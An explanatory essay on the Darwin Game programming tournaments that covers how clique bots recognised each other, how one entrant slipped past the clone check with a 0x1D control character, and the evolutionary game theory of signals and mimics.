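One possible fix is to store the phrase as a hash. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. The squirrel could have hashed every line in its opponent's code and looked for a match with a stored hash of the Neo line. Anyone who read the squirrel's code would then have learned that it was looking for a phrase, but not which one. Even so, a line from a famous film would have been a poor choice, because a rival could hash thousands of film quotations and compare them with the stored hash.

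Even with hashing, A Very Social Bot would still have had to display the line, so anyone who could read both programs would have gained almost as much as before. Hashing is more useful when a rival has seen only the checker. For example, if Multicore's helpers had leaked the code of a PasswordBot that stored a hash, the leak would not have revealed the phrase the main bot had to carry.

The squirrel could also have stored a hash of its partner's entire payload. An impostor would then have had to copy the payload exactly, without adding instructions of its own. But the copy would still have played 5 in round 150, as the original did, and collected the same 500 points for a different player. The hash would have guaranteed how the opponent played without identifying who had entered it. The partners also could not both have used this method on each other, because each hash would have been part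 of the text that the other program hashed, so adding one would have made the other wrong.

Another fix is to change the phrase every round. This doesn't help when players submit only once, because each member's program must contain all its future phrases from the start, and a rival who obtains the code can copy the whole list. It works better when players can resubmit, because a phrase that rivals read in one round is out of date in the next. But members then have to agree on new phrases in private and update their programs on time. One of the ten people on the clones' list never submitted anything. If members missed updates at the same rate, two members would both be up to date only 81 per cent of the time.

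A chain of hashes would remove the need to update the checker. The carrier's author picks a secret string and hashes it 100 times in succession, and the ally's checker stores only the last result. The carrier displays the 99th result in the first round, the 98th in the second, and so on. The checker hashes what it finds once in the first round and twice in the second, then compares the result with the stored string. A rival who reads the 98th result can calculate the 99th but not the 97th, which the next round requires. An insider with the original string can still produce every phrase in the chain.

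### Decoys

A decoy phrase is meant to expose people who copy it. It has to go somewhere other than the carrier, such as in the checker, because a real ally that displayed it would look like a copier. The squirrel's code could have conspicuously searched for a decoy line and then played 3 against any bot that carried it. This would have caught a rival who skimmed the code for quoted strings, but not one who read the next few lines or tested an impostor against the squirrel before submitting it.

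No contestant is on record as having tried this with a phrase, but Vanilla_cabs did something similar by leaving a known weakness in early versions of the clones' code to see who would report it. Of the first three people who saw the code, only Lanrian did. In *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*, Taleuntum recalls thinking the weakness might be a test and therefore claiming to have been too busy to review the code. philh replied, "I don't see anything I want to flag", and Vanilla_cabs put the chance that philh was hiding something at 80 per cent.

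The test gave Vanilla_cabs good information, but Vanilla_cabs could make little use of it. Vanilla_cabs had planned to ask whoever reported the flaw to look for subtler ones, but distrusted Lanrian too, because Lanrian had asked for changes that made the clones easier to simulate. The clique was also close to its minimum size, so Vanilla_cabs kept all three tested members. Multicore, who did betray the clique, joined later and was not tested.

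A second decoy came about almost by accident. While looking for a new hole in the clone check, philh persuaded Vanilla_cabs to let members add one harmless line, foo = 'bar', outside the usual limits of the payload. lsusr then told philh privately that the line would get a bot disqualified. philh kept quiet about this, hoping another member would wonder what the line was for and include it just in case.

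A member called simon did this, and explained in the comments on *The Darwin Game* that the line had seemed harmless and that somebody might have been using it as a recognition signal to boost a chosen bot. Nobody has said that any bot checked for it. lsusr withdrew the ruling as a misunderstanding, and simon's bot stayed in the game. simon had also said that it would make more sense to read a codeword directly from the payload, which is what the Neo and Morpheus bots did.

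## Recognition by comparing whole programs

A program can copy a verification phrase without cooperating, because the phrase doesn't affect its moves. A stricter check compares the opponent's entire program with the bot's own. Programs with the same text respond the same way to the same inputs, so a player who copied the whole program would also copy its behaviour.

### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form in a 2004 paper, *Program Equilibrium*. In a game between programs that can read each other's code, a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could have scored higher by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

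The program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma, since a player who switches to another program scores at most 1 instead of 3. The same is true in other games if the punishment leaves the switcher worse off than the agreement did. In the Darwin Game, a program that alternates with its copies and plays 3 against everyone else holds a switcher to 2 points a turn, compared with 2.5 under the agreement. If it played 5 instead, the switcher would get nothing. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least the score they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize it.

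A program needs its own text to make the comparison. It can generate that text itself, a technique called quining, which a commenter on *The Darwin Game* described as "trivial but annoying". lsusr offered to supply a function for this, and the clones of 2020 used one that returned a bot's own source code.

Requiring identical text rejects programs that would have kept the agreement. If one player writes "return 2" and another writes "return 5 - 3", the two expressions give the same move, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. A renamed variable or an extra blank line has the same effect. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, so a practical check has to list the differences it will ignore. Later work on proof-based cooperation replaced text comparison with proofs about what the opponent will do.

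Identical programs in the Darwin Game also need some difference that both can see so that they can decide, without wasting turns, which one plays the first 3.

### The CloneBot template

Vanilla_cabs argued in a recruiting post that the clique of 2001 had failed because it could not make members keep to the agreed strategy. To fix this, Vanilla_cabs proposed CloneBot, a program that would cooperate fully only with opponents running the same code, and promised, "No way to cheat that!" CloneBot included payloads because identical programs would only tie.

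*Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order* includes the final template as Taleuntum submitted it. Its clone check has four steps:

1. Break both programs into lines with splitlines(), one of Python's built-in text functions. Replace tabs with spaces, remove spaces at the ends of lines, and join the lines up again.
2. Look for the heading "def payload(self) :" in the opponent's text. If it is missing, treat the opponent as an outsider.
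3. Cut both texts at the last such heading. If the parts before it differ at all, treat the opponent as an outsider.
4. Check that every line after the heading starts with eight spaces, apart from blank lines and the one exception philh had negotiated.

The fourth step relies on indentation, which Python uses to group lines. In the template, each of the bot's functions is indented four spaces and its contents start at eight. A line below the payload heading that is indented fewer than eight spaces would therefore lie outside the payload.

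Early versions lacked the eight-space rule, the weakness Vanilla_cabs left open to see who would report it. Python lets a program define the same function twice and uses the later definition. A member could have put a second "move" function below the payload, and the bot would have used it from the first turn while the text above still matched the template. philh planned to do this. Taleuntum usually wrote C++, which forbids two definitions of one function, and assumed that Python did too. Taleuntum planned instead to add a function called \_\_new\_\_, which Python runs whenever it creates an object. Vanilla_cabs had not known about this second method, but the eight-space rule blocked both.

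The payloads supplied the difference that two clones needed to alternate. Each clone checked whether its payload came first in alphabetical order, and whether the difference in length plus the round number was odd. It opened with 3 if both answers were the same, and with 2 otherwise. Two clones always got opposite answers to the first question and the same answer to the second, so exactly one of them opened with 3. From the second turn on, each copied the other's last move. Vanilla_cabs included the lengths because, without them, a payload near the start of the alphabet would have gone first against nearly everyone in one round and second in the next.

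The shared code also set how members treated outsiders. Vanilla_cabs first considered attacking at once if the clique was large, but a reader suggested cooperating early and becoming harsher as the clique grew. The final template cooperated early and became harsher based on the round number. After a clone had taken 3 points from an outsider that played 2, it always offered the next 3 to the outsider until round 10, but the probability of doing so fell to zero by round 60. When both bots played 3, the clone became less likely to back down in later rounds, and it never did after 50 turns of a pairing.

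The effect on a simple cooperator was severe. The table gives approximate average scores, calculated from the template, for 100 turns between a clone and a tit-for-tat bot that opens with 2.

| Round | Chance that the clone offers the next 3 | Points for each bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100% | about 250 |
| 20 | 80% | about 85 |
| 30 | 60% | about 50 |
| 60 to 89 | 0% | 3 for the clone, 2 for the other |

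Once the clone kept a 3 for itself, the tit-for-tat bot copied it, and the two often got stuck on 3 and 3. The clones therefore gave up nearly as many points as they denied to others. This strategy makes sense only for a clique that already makes up most of the pool. The template could not check whether the clique was that large, because bots received the round number but not the population shares.

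The program equilibrium result does not cover this loss because it concerns a two-player game, while a tournament entry also had to score against more than forty outsiders. A member that kept the clones' cooperation but dropped their policy towards outsiders would do better than a loyal member, and the clone check was supposed to prevent this.

Measure, who did not join the clique, objected to the plan itself. If the clones eliminated everyone else, the survivors would be back where the contest had started, so players would be better off without a clique. But once others had joined, each remaining player would do better by joining too, which Measure called "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium". Vanilla_cabs replied that the rules allowed coordination and that other players might be forming cliques in secret. Measure had also asked potential members how surprised they would be if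 somebody got around the code check. After somebody did, lsusr quoted the question in *The Darwin Game*.

### The 0x1D bypass

Ten people pledged to submit clones. Eight did, one submitted nothing, and Multicore submitted a mimic called EarlyBirdMimicBot. Members had expected the check to work. Before the results, philh estimated a 5 per cent chance that a bot would pass as a clone without acting like one, and later called that estimate embarrassing.

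Multicore wanted a program that matched the template in the checker but, from the first turn, ran different code. Multicore first tried the form feed, an old control character for starting a new page, hoping that Python would treat it as a line break and the checker would not. This failed because splitlines() turned every form feed into an ordinary line break before the comparison. Multicore then read Python's source code for handling indentation but found nothing useful. A mixture of tabs and spaces might have worked in Python 2, but Python 3 rejects any mixture whose meaning depends on the width of a tab.

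The next morning, Multicore looked instead for a character that splitlines() treats as a line break and Python does not. The group separator, a control character with the code 0x1D, is one. A Python comment starts with a # and runs to the end of the line, so it continues past a group separator.

Multicore kept the template's text in order but, from the first comment in the "move" function onwards, replaced every line break with 0x1D. In shortened form, with ␝ standing for the group separator, the file looked like this:

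```
    def move(self, previous=None) :
        self.turn = len(self.myMoves) # the current turn␝ [rest of the template] ␝    def payload(self) :
        [Multicore's own code]
```

The checker broke the long line at each ␝ and recovered the template exactly. It then found the payload heading, followed by lines that each started with eight spaces, and accepted the program as a clone. Python parsed the same program as a "move" function with one line of template code, a very long comment, and then Multicore's code. The payload heading was part of the comment, so the code the checker treated as a payload was the rest of "move" and ran on every turn of every pairing.

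The template's opening section came before the first replaced line break, so it still ran normally. The mimic could identify clones with the clique's own test because that section contained the clone check. Multicore's code alternated with the clones until round 90, as a clone would, and was then meant to treat them like any other opponent. Against outsiders, it followed a separate strategy that kept cooperating after the clones had stopped.

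The bypass could still have failed on submission. Vanilla_cabs had encouraged members to use the contest's web form, but Multicore sent a code repository instead and got lsusr to promise to preserve the special characters. The program passed both Vanilla_cabs's checking tool and Multicore's own tests. Before the results, Multicore still estimated a 30 per cent chance that the bot would crash or fail the clone check, and a 50 per cent chance of winning.

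A program that passed the check could also have exploited the clones, because they copied whatever their opponent had just played. Multicore later worked out that playing 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 in a loop would average 2 points a turn and leave the clone with 1, whereas normal cooperation would have given each of them 2.5. With eight clones and one mimic in the pool, Multicore judged that the damage to the clones would not have been worth the half point a turn the mimic would lose. The mimic cooperated with the clones even though the check did not constrain its moves.

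### What a sound check would need

Step 1 of the clone check changes the text of each program, turning A into N(A), before step 3 compares them. The check establishes that N(A) equals N(B) up to the payload heading, and the clique needed this to imply that A and B would behave alike before round 90. This follows only if Python ignores every difference that N removes. N replaced both the ordinary line break and 0x1D with the same character, but replacing a line break with 0x1D can turn a working program into a comment.

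The simplest safe choice is to compare the raw text. But Windows marks the end of a line differently from other systems, so members with otherwise identical code could have failed to recognise each other. A member who had raised this problem before the contest raised it again when others discussed repairs in the comments on *The Darwin Game*.

One member thought that avoiding splitlines() would have been enough. Another doubted it, because the check still had to find lines below the payload heading with too little indentation, and it seemed just as likely to miss a character that Python treats as a line break as to split at one that Python doesn't. The doubt was justified, because Python resets its indentation count to zero at a form feed. A line with eight spaces, a form feed and four more spaces therefore counts as indented by four. A checker that split the text only at ordinary line breaks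 would have counted eight spaces and accepted the line, and a member could have used such a line to define a second "move" function. The splitlines() call that let in the group separator had been blocking this trick.

The discussion then led to a better repair, which was to compare the text above the payload heading without splitting it, and to use splitlines() only to check the indentation below the heading. Multicore's file would have failed the first check, and a form feed would have failed the second. Windows line endings would need a separate rule to convert them to ordinary ones, which is safe because Python treats the two alike. This repair would have stopped every method that members are known to have tried.

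Before the deadline, another member had suggested requiring the payload to fit on one line, with semicolons between the statements. This would have inconvenienced everyone. The member thought it might drive people out of the clique, and Vanilla_cabs feared that some would submit programs that did not run. It also would not have stopped a determined cheat if the line came below the payload heading, as in the template. Python can run a program stored as a single string, so Multicore's 250 lines could have gone on one line.

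Nobody in the discussion proposed using Python's own parser, although AbstractSpyTreeBot's author had already used it for another purpose. The parser converts a program into a tree of statements and discards the comments. If the clones had compared trees, Multicore's tree would have lacked most of the template, and the check would have rejected it. Members whose programs differed only in comments or spacing would still have matched. This method would reject harmless rewrites such as "5 - 3" for "2", but it would not need a list of characters that Python might handle unexpectedly.

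### The field and the three runs

The 2020 contest had 54 entries.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Loyal clones | 8 |
| Multicore's mimic | 1 |
| PasswordBots, which fed points to the mimic | 2 |
| An alliance of two players | 2 |
| Other players' bots | 20 |
| Simple bots written by lsusr | 21 |

The loyal clones thus made up about 15 per cent of the pool at the start. lsusr published results from three runs of the same contest, the first two of which had mistakes.

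| | Run without AbstractSpyTreeBot | The Mutant Game | Official game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal clones | All died between rounds 42 and 60 | Outlasted all outsiders | All died before round 90 |
| Multicore's mimic | First of four winners listed at round 500 | Died in round 243 | Only survivor at round 1208 |
| Others that did well | BendBot, MeasureBot and LiamGoddard, also listed as winners | CliqueZviBot, a loyal clone, won | Insub's CooperateBot came second and BendBot third |

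The official game and the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot went much the same way. MeasureBot, Measure's entry, led at first, but Multicore's mimic overtook it while the clones became much harsher towards outsiders. In *The Darwin Game*, lsusr wrote that the mimic took the lead "off the backs of the Clone Army". A commenter there explained more precisely that the mimic and the clones earned equally from each other, so the mimic was not exploiting them. But the clones and the outsiders were reducing each other's scores, while the mimic cooperated with both.

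The order in which bots disappeared in that run fits this account. The tit-for-tat bots disappeared between rounds 22 and 40, and the clones between rounds 42 and 60. By the calculation above, a clone and a tit-for-tat bot that met in round 30 would have earned about a fifth of what they could have, while the mimic was still getting the full 250 from every clone.

The Mutant Game turned out differently because of its two engine errors. With the round number stuck at 0, the clones never became harsher, so the mimic gained less from its good standing with them. The other error, which mixed up previous moves, hurt outsiders that relied on responding to their opponents. By round 30, according to *The Mutant Game*, the mimic led with 1,013 copies, but four clones were close behind with 888 to 950 each. The last outsider died out in round 46.

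After that, the result depended on the rule for choosing which clone played the first 3, because the errors let the same bot in each pair win by 300 points to 200 every time they met. The rule could also produce circular results. If payloads X, Y and Z are in alphabetical order and only Y has an odd number of characters, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. *The Mutant Game* compares the clones' contest to rock, paper, scissors. The mimic took part on the same terms as a loyal clone and lost, so this run shows little about how much the bypass would have helped under the intended rules.

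### Why the runs cannot measure the bypass

All three runs included the bypass. After the official game, Multicore asked "Who wins without me?" and considered using lsusr's published code to find out, but would not promise to do it soon. No such rerun is on record.

Multicore's bot also benefited from giving way to persistent attackers in the early rounds, when many of the simple bots were still alive, and from having the PasswordBots. Vanilla_cabs thought the clique had probably been instrumental in Multicore's victory. Multicore guessed that the best additional entry for the same pool would have been another mimic with MeasureBot's opening strategy. Both knew the programs well, but neither had tested their claim.

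Bots outside the clique also did well. The runner-up in the official game was a short program that never passed the clone check. It opened with 2, copied its opponent's last move if their last moves added up to 5, and otherwise chose between two moves at random. In the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot, three outsiders and the mimic were still alive when lsusr stopped at round 500. The clones might have collapsed even without a traitor, because their template lost them so many points against cooperators from about round 20.

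A useful rerun would have to specify what replaced the bypass. One option is to restore the ordinary line breaks above Multicore's code and move that code into a normal program with the same strategy. The clones would then treat it as an outsider, and the change in its results would show what it gained from passing the check. Another option is to replace Multicore with a ninth loyal clone, which would show whether the clique lost because it was one member short. Either test would need many repetitions because the engine paired copies at random. Mowshowitz, who had entered BendBot, noticed large, seemingly random jumps in the published graphs and asked whether a second run would look the same.

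## How imitation spreads through a population

The published runs can't show how much a bot gains from a false signal because the 2020 bots differed in too many ways. A model can leave out every difference except whether a bot uses the signal and whether it keeps the agreement that the signal represents.

### The update rule and the critical size

Suppose program i has share xᵢ of the pool and averages fᵢ points per pairing, while the pool as a whole averages f̄. Because shares of the points become shares of the pool in the Darwin Game, the program's next share is

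xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄.

Biologists call this rule the replicator dynamic. A program that scores above the pool's average grows, and one that scores below it shrinks.

The rule also gives the size that a clique needs. Suppose members score 250 with each other and outsiders score 250 with each other, but when a member meets an outsider the member scores p and the outsider scores q. If members have share c and outsiders have share o, the members grow faster when

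c(250 − q) > o(250 − p).

The left side is what outsiders lose by meeting members instead of cooperative bots, and the right side is what members lose by attacking outsiders. For a clique that plays a steady 3, this condition gives the thresholds stated earlier. The threshold is 40 per cent of the pool against outsiders that keep alternating and half against outsiders that refuse to give way. There is no minimum against outsiders that always give way, because p is then 300 and the right side is negative.

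### Mimics that cooperate with everyone

As an illustration, take a pool in which any two bots that cooperate score 250 each, while a member and an outsider both insist on 3 and score nothing. Add a share m of mimics like those of 2001, which carry the signal and cooperate with everybody. The average scores are:

- 250(c + m) for a member
- 250 for a mimic
- 250(m + o) for an outsider

The mimics are worth the same to members and outsiders, so members outgrow outsiders only if c is greater than o.

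Without mimics, a clique with 52 per cent of the pool scores 130 and the outsiders score 120, so the clique's share rises to 54 per cent in the next round. The ratio of members to outsiders squares every round, so the growth soon speeds up, and after six rounds the clique has more than 99 per cent of the pool.

Now suppose that six of those 52 percentage points belong to mimics. The members still average 130, because the mimics cooperate with them as promised. But the mimics also cooperate with the outsiders, who average 135 instead of 120. The betrayal therefore harms the clique by lifting the outsiders' average above the members', even though no member loses a point. The pool averages 139.6, and the next shares are about 0.428 for members, 0.107 for mimics and 0.464 for outsiders. The table continues the calculation.

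| Round | Members | Mimics | Outsiders | Member's score | Mimic's score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | 6.0% | 48.0% | 130 | 250 | 135 |
| 1 | 42.8% | 10.7% | 46.4% | 134 | 250 | 143 |
| 2 | 38.1% | 17.8% | 44.1% | 140 | 250 | 155 |
| 3 | 32.1% | 26.9% | 41.0% | 147 | 250 | 170 |
| 5 | 19.8% | 45.3% | 34.9% | 163 | 250 | 200 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 68.1% | 27.3% | 182 | 250 | 238 |
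| 20 | 0.3% | 74.6% | 25.1% | 187 | 250 | 249 |

Mimics outscore outsiders only because clique members cooperate with mimics and attack outsiders. The difference is 250c points, so it shrinks as the clique shrinks and reaches zero when no members remain. By then mimics make up three-quarters of the pool, but their share can grow no further. Sending the signal no longer benefits them, and if it lowers their score at all, they do worse than outsiders.

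The final division can be worked out without going through the rounds. The pool's average is 250(1 − 2co), so the update rule gives

c′ − o′ = (c − o) / (1 − 2co) and m′ = m / (1 − 2co).

The gap between the members' and outsiders' shares grows by the same factor as the mimics' share, so the ratio (c − o)/m never changes. In the example it is −0.02/0.06, or minus one-third, so once the members are gone, there must be one outsider for every three mimics. The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of mimics among the clique's original 52 points.

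| Mimics at the start | Loyal members at the start | What eventually remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | Members only |
| 1% | 51% | 75% members, 25% mimics |
| 2% | 50% | 50% members, 50% mimics |
| 3% | 49% | 25% members, 75% mimics |
| 4% | 48% | Mimics only |
| 6% | 46% | 75% mimics, 25% outsiders |
| 10% | 42% | 62.5% mimics, 37.5% outsiders |

When mimics make up one to three per cent of the pool, the clique still wipes out the outsiders but doesn't take over the whole pool. The clique outscores the outsiders if the share of loyal members, c, exceeds the share of outsiders, o, but it scores above the pool's average only if c exceeds one half. With 49 per cent loyal members and 3 per cent mimics, the clique's share falls in every round, but the outsiders' share falls faster.

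The table also shows what each author in the clique can gain by switching to a mimic. Suppose each entry starts with 1 per cent of the pool. If all 52 authors stay loyal, each ends with about 1.9 per cent. If up to four switch, each of those who switched ends with 25 per cent. With more than four mimics, each gets less, but a loyal member gets nothing once there are four. So each author does better by switching, whatever the others do. If all 52 switch, however, there is no clique left to exploit and each stays at 1 per cent. The clique's authors therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, which is the point Mowshowitz made from the class party.

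The real incentive in 2001 was weaker than this, since some outsiders gave way to the clique and the game stopped after 200 rounds.

### Mimics that defect on members

A mimic can also turn on the members themselves. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a pool that consists only of members, who cooperate with any bot that carries the signal, and mimics, which carry it and always defect. If the mimics' share is m, then

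- a member averages 3(1 − m)
- a mimic averages 5(1 − m) + m, or 5 − 4m

A mimic's lead is 2 − m points, where m is the mimics' share of the pool. The lead is always between 1 and 2, so the mimics' share grows whether they are rare or common. The pool's average is 3 − m − m², which falls from 3 with no mimics to 1 with only mimics. If mimics start at 1 per cent of the pool, they reach 58 per cent after nine rounds and 97 per cent after twelve, when the average is 1.09.

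The two kinds of mimic have opposite effects on everyone's scores. In the example with outsiders, the pool's average score rises from about 140 towards 250 as the mimics spread, because the members they replace had been attacking half the pool. Mimics that defect lower scores as they spread, because they eliminate the cooperation they exploit.

A record of past behaviour can remedy this only if it contains the right kind of information. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study a large population whose members meet at random and see a few of each partner's earlier moves against other people. They assume that a small fraction of players follow fixed habits whatever the payoff. They prove that, under these conditions, universal defection is the only robust equilibrium in any prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector.

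Under the traditional prisoner's dilemma payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. A player therefore has the most reason to defect against a partner with a clean record, which removes the reward for keeping one. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can hold in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only how a partner treated those who cooperated with it.

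In 2001, even that record would have favoured the mimics, because the loyal members were the ones that attacked cooperative outsiders.

### Robson's secret handshake

The discussion so far has assumed that the clique already exists. The economist Arthur Robson asked how a signal could get started in a population where no one cooperated. His argument uses the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a strategy such that a rare alternative can't spread once nearly everyone plays it. John Maynard Smith introduced the concept in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

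Some games have several stable strategies, and a population can be stuck with a poor one. Suppose two players score 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population that always plays B, anyone who tries A scores nothing. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, introduces a mutant with a costless signal. It plays B against anyone without the signal and A against anyone with it. If these mutants make up a share s of the population, they average 1 + s while everyone else averages 1. They lose nothing while rare and gain once they meet each other. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) adds that this is possible when the existing population either doesn't see the signal or doesn't benefit from seeing it.

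In this coordination game, nobody gains by faking the signal, because an impostor that displays it and then plays B against a signaller's A scores nothing. The better outcome is stable on its own, so the population needs the signal only to reach it.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma starts the same way. Signallers defect against strangers and cooperate with each other, so in a population of plain defectors, who average 1, they average 1 + 2s, where s is the signallers' share of the population. But mutual cooperation is not stable in this game, and Robson concludes that a population can reach it only temporarily. An impostor that signals and then defects gets 5 from each signaller and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 4s, so it outscores both signallers and plain defectors as long as any signallers remain. Signallers outscore plain defectors only while there are fewer than twice as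 many impostors as signallers.

Once the signallers have died out, the impostors score 1 like any other defector. If sending the signal lowers their score even slightly, plain defectors replace them. Either way, the population consists entirely of defectors again, and a mutant with a different signal can repeat the invasion. The old impostors cannot exploit it until one of them happens to acquire the new signal.

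Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, calculated what fraction of the time such a population would cooperate if sending the signal reduced the sender's payoff. The fraction approaches one half as mutations become extremely rare. Roughly, the population then spends almost all its time waiting for the next mutant, and if the mutant that starts cooperation is about as likely to appear as the one that ends it, the two waits are about equally long. In the journal version, they claim only that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time".

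Wiseman and Yilankaya found in simulations that cooperation could last for long periods when mutations were more frequent. It did best when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and one-sided defection gained little. To their surprise, a larger reward for one-sided defection increased cooperation in some cases.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) finds the same difference between the games as Robson did. Signals produce nearly complete coordination in the stag hunt, where cooperation is already a stable outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives alongside exploitation. Very strong selection helps exploitative responses, while a moderate rate of new signals helps cooperation.

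The cycle continues only if new signals keep appearing, so a tournament with a single deadline can go through it at most once. The students of 2001 could have agreed on a new opening after the betrayal, but their bots were already running.

Robson was more hopeful about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where his argument seemed to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable". When the game is repeated, a signaller can punish an impostor after the first betrayal, which can make cooperation stable once it is established.

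### Green beards and tags

Biologists encountered the same problem when studying genes. Helping relatives can favour a gene for helpfulness because relatives are likely to carry it too. In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that would give its carriers a green beard and make them help anyone else who had one, related or not. Such a gene is vulnerable to mutants that have the beard but not the helpfulness, since they receive help without giving any.

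A green beard is reliable only while the same gene produces both the beard and the behaviour. The 2020 clone check tried to create such a link by using a bot's own text as its signal, but Multicore's control character broke the link.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated a milder version. Each of 100 agents has a numerical tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen agent, and it helps if their tags differ by at most its own T. Helping lowers its score by 0.1 and raises the other agent's by 1. Each agent then compares its score with that of another agent, and the one with the higher score leaves the offspring. Offspring inherit both numbers, but there is a one in ten chance that the tag is replaced at random and a separate one in ten chance that the tolerance shifts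 slightly.

Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped on 73.6 per cent of occasions, although they had no memory and seldom met twice. The rate fell to 4.3 per cent when agents had two chances per generation instead of three, and to 2.2 per cent when helping cost 0.6.

Much of the time, between 75 and 80 per cent of the agents had tags close enough to help one another. Tolerance within this cluster slowly drifted upwards because there was little pressure to keep it low. Then a mutant would appear with a similar tag and an unusually low tolerance. It received help from most of the cluster and gave little in return, so its descendants multiplied and the old cluster died out. But the descendants had all inherited the same tag, so they helped each other, and the overall rate of cooperation recovered.

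That last step depends on a rule of the model. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always had to help each other. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) reran the simulation, changing only this rule so that tolerance could fall very slightly below zero. An agent with negative tolerance helps nobody, not even an agent with an identical tag. The rate of helping fell from 73.6 per cent to 1.48 per cent. They concluded that the original model had built in cooperation between similar agents.

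Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod replicated this result but disputed its meaning. In a reply published alongside the criticism, they argued that the modified model produced too many agents that never helped. Their original settings allow a rough estimate of how many. A typical change in tolerance was about 0.01, and a newly dominant cluster had an average tolerance of 0.010. An agent at that average would have had about a 16 per cent chance of falling below zero each time its tolerance changed, so roughly one or two of every 100 offspring would have been born as cheats each generation.

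When they made such mutations less common, or put the refusal to help in a separate on-off trait, cooperation returned, though how much depended on the settings. They agreed that cheats could invade any single tag group, but argued that another group with more reliable helpers could then replace it, as a new handshake does in Robson's cycle. They also noted that some tags are harder to copy than others, such as an accent.

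Roberts and Sherratt seem to have the stronger argument about the 2001 paper, since its headline figure did not hold after a small, realistic change. Axelrod later partly agreed with them. Axelrod (2005), a paper from his group, describes the 2001 result as assuming a bias in favour of similar others, and finds that without this bias, tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation.

In *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen modelled a population in which individuals interact mostly with their neighbours, and separate genes control beard colour and the tendency to help. They found that helping did better when the two genes were loosely linked than when the link was fixed, because a loose link allowed many colours to coexist. Cheats that acquire one colour don't harm helpers with other colours, and because the population is spread out in space,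 helpers with the same colour tend to be close together.

| Model | Can an agent carry the tag without helping its double? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riolo and colleagues | No | Agents help on 73.6% of occasions |
| Roberts and Sherratt | Yes, through negative tolerance | Agents help on 1.48% of occasions |
| Reply by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod | Yes, through rarer mutations or a separate trait | Cooperation emerges, to a varying extent |
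| Jansen and van Baalen | Yes, through a separate gene | Helping persists if there are many tags and neighbours interact |

The Darwin Game tournaments lacked both conditions that protect helpers in Jansen and van Baalen's model. Copies had no neighbours, because the organiser paired them at random, and no new tags could appear after the deadline.

### Handshakes that evolved in simulation

Handshakes performed very well in a large study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but most of their opponents had not learned them. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) took 164 strategies from a public library and tested every pair in populations of 2 to 14 individuals.

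The researchers used a Moran process, which keeps the population's size fixed. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its score, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. There are no mutations, so one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. A strategy's chance of doing so is its fixation probability. If two strategies score equally well in a population of 14, the strategy of a single newcomer has a 1/14 chance of taking over, or about 7 per cent, and the strategy of the 13 residents has a chance of about 93 per cent.

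The best defender was CollectiveStrategy, which cooperates on its first move and defects on its second. After that, it cooperates only with opponents that opened the same way and have not defected since. TF1 and TF2, two strategies that Knight and colleagues evolved for the study, came second and third. The researchers started each candidate with half the population and rewarded it for taking over. Within 50 generations, both had developed an opening sequence that their own copies recognised, although nobody had programmed a handshake into them. TF3, which the researchers evolved with a small amount of noise, did not develop one. The table gives averages over all opponents in populations of 14.

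| Strategy | Opening it recognises | 13 residents keep the population |
|---|---|---|
| CollectiveStrategy | Cooperate, defect | 99.84% |
| TF1 | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 99.73% |
| TF2 | Cooperate, defect, defect | 99.49% |
| Handshake | Cooperate, defect | 98.12% |
| TF3 | None | 95.89% |
| Equal scores, for comparison | | 92.86% |

A handshake defends so well because an invader is outnumbered. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and ignoring the opening moves, each of 13 residents cooperates with 12 others and averages about 2.85 a turn. The lone invader meets 13 opponents that defect, so it averages at most 1. Its chance of being the next to reproduce is then about 2.6 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent if all scored alike. Its chance of taking over the population also depends on how its copies treat each other. By the standard formula for a Moran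 process, that chance is about 1 in 12,000 if they defect against each other and about 1 in 215 if they cooperate. Against CollectiveStrategy, the average invader succeeds 0.16 per cent of the time, or about 1 in 600, which is between the two estimates.

The signal has to include at least one defection, because many ordinary strategies open by only cooperating and would match an all-cooperation signal. Defecting on the first move would be risky, since some strategies punish it for the rest of the match. Knight and colleagues therefore regard the sequences that emerged as close to optimal.

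The same strategies did less well as invaders. CollectiveStrategy ranked 23rd when it started as a single newcomer among 14, TF2 30th and TF1 46th. The best invader, a strategy evolved to score well in tournaments, took over the population 21 per cent of the time on average. A newcomer meets mostly strangers, so a bot that defects against them earns little.

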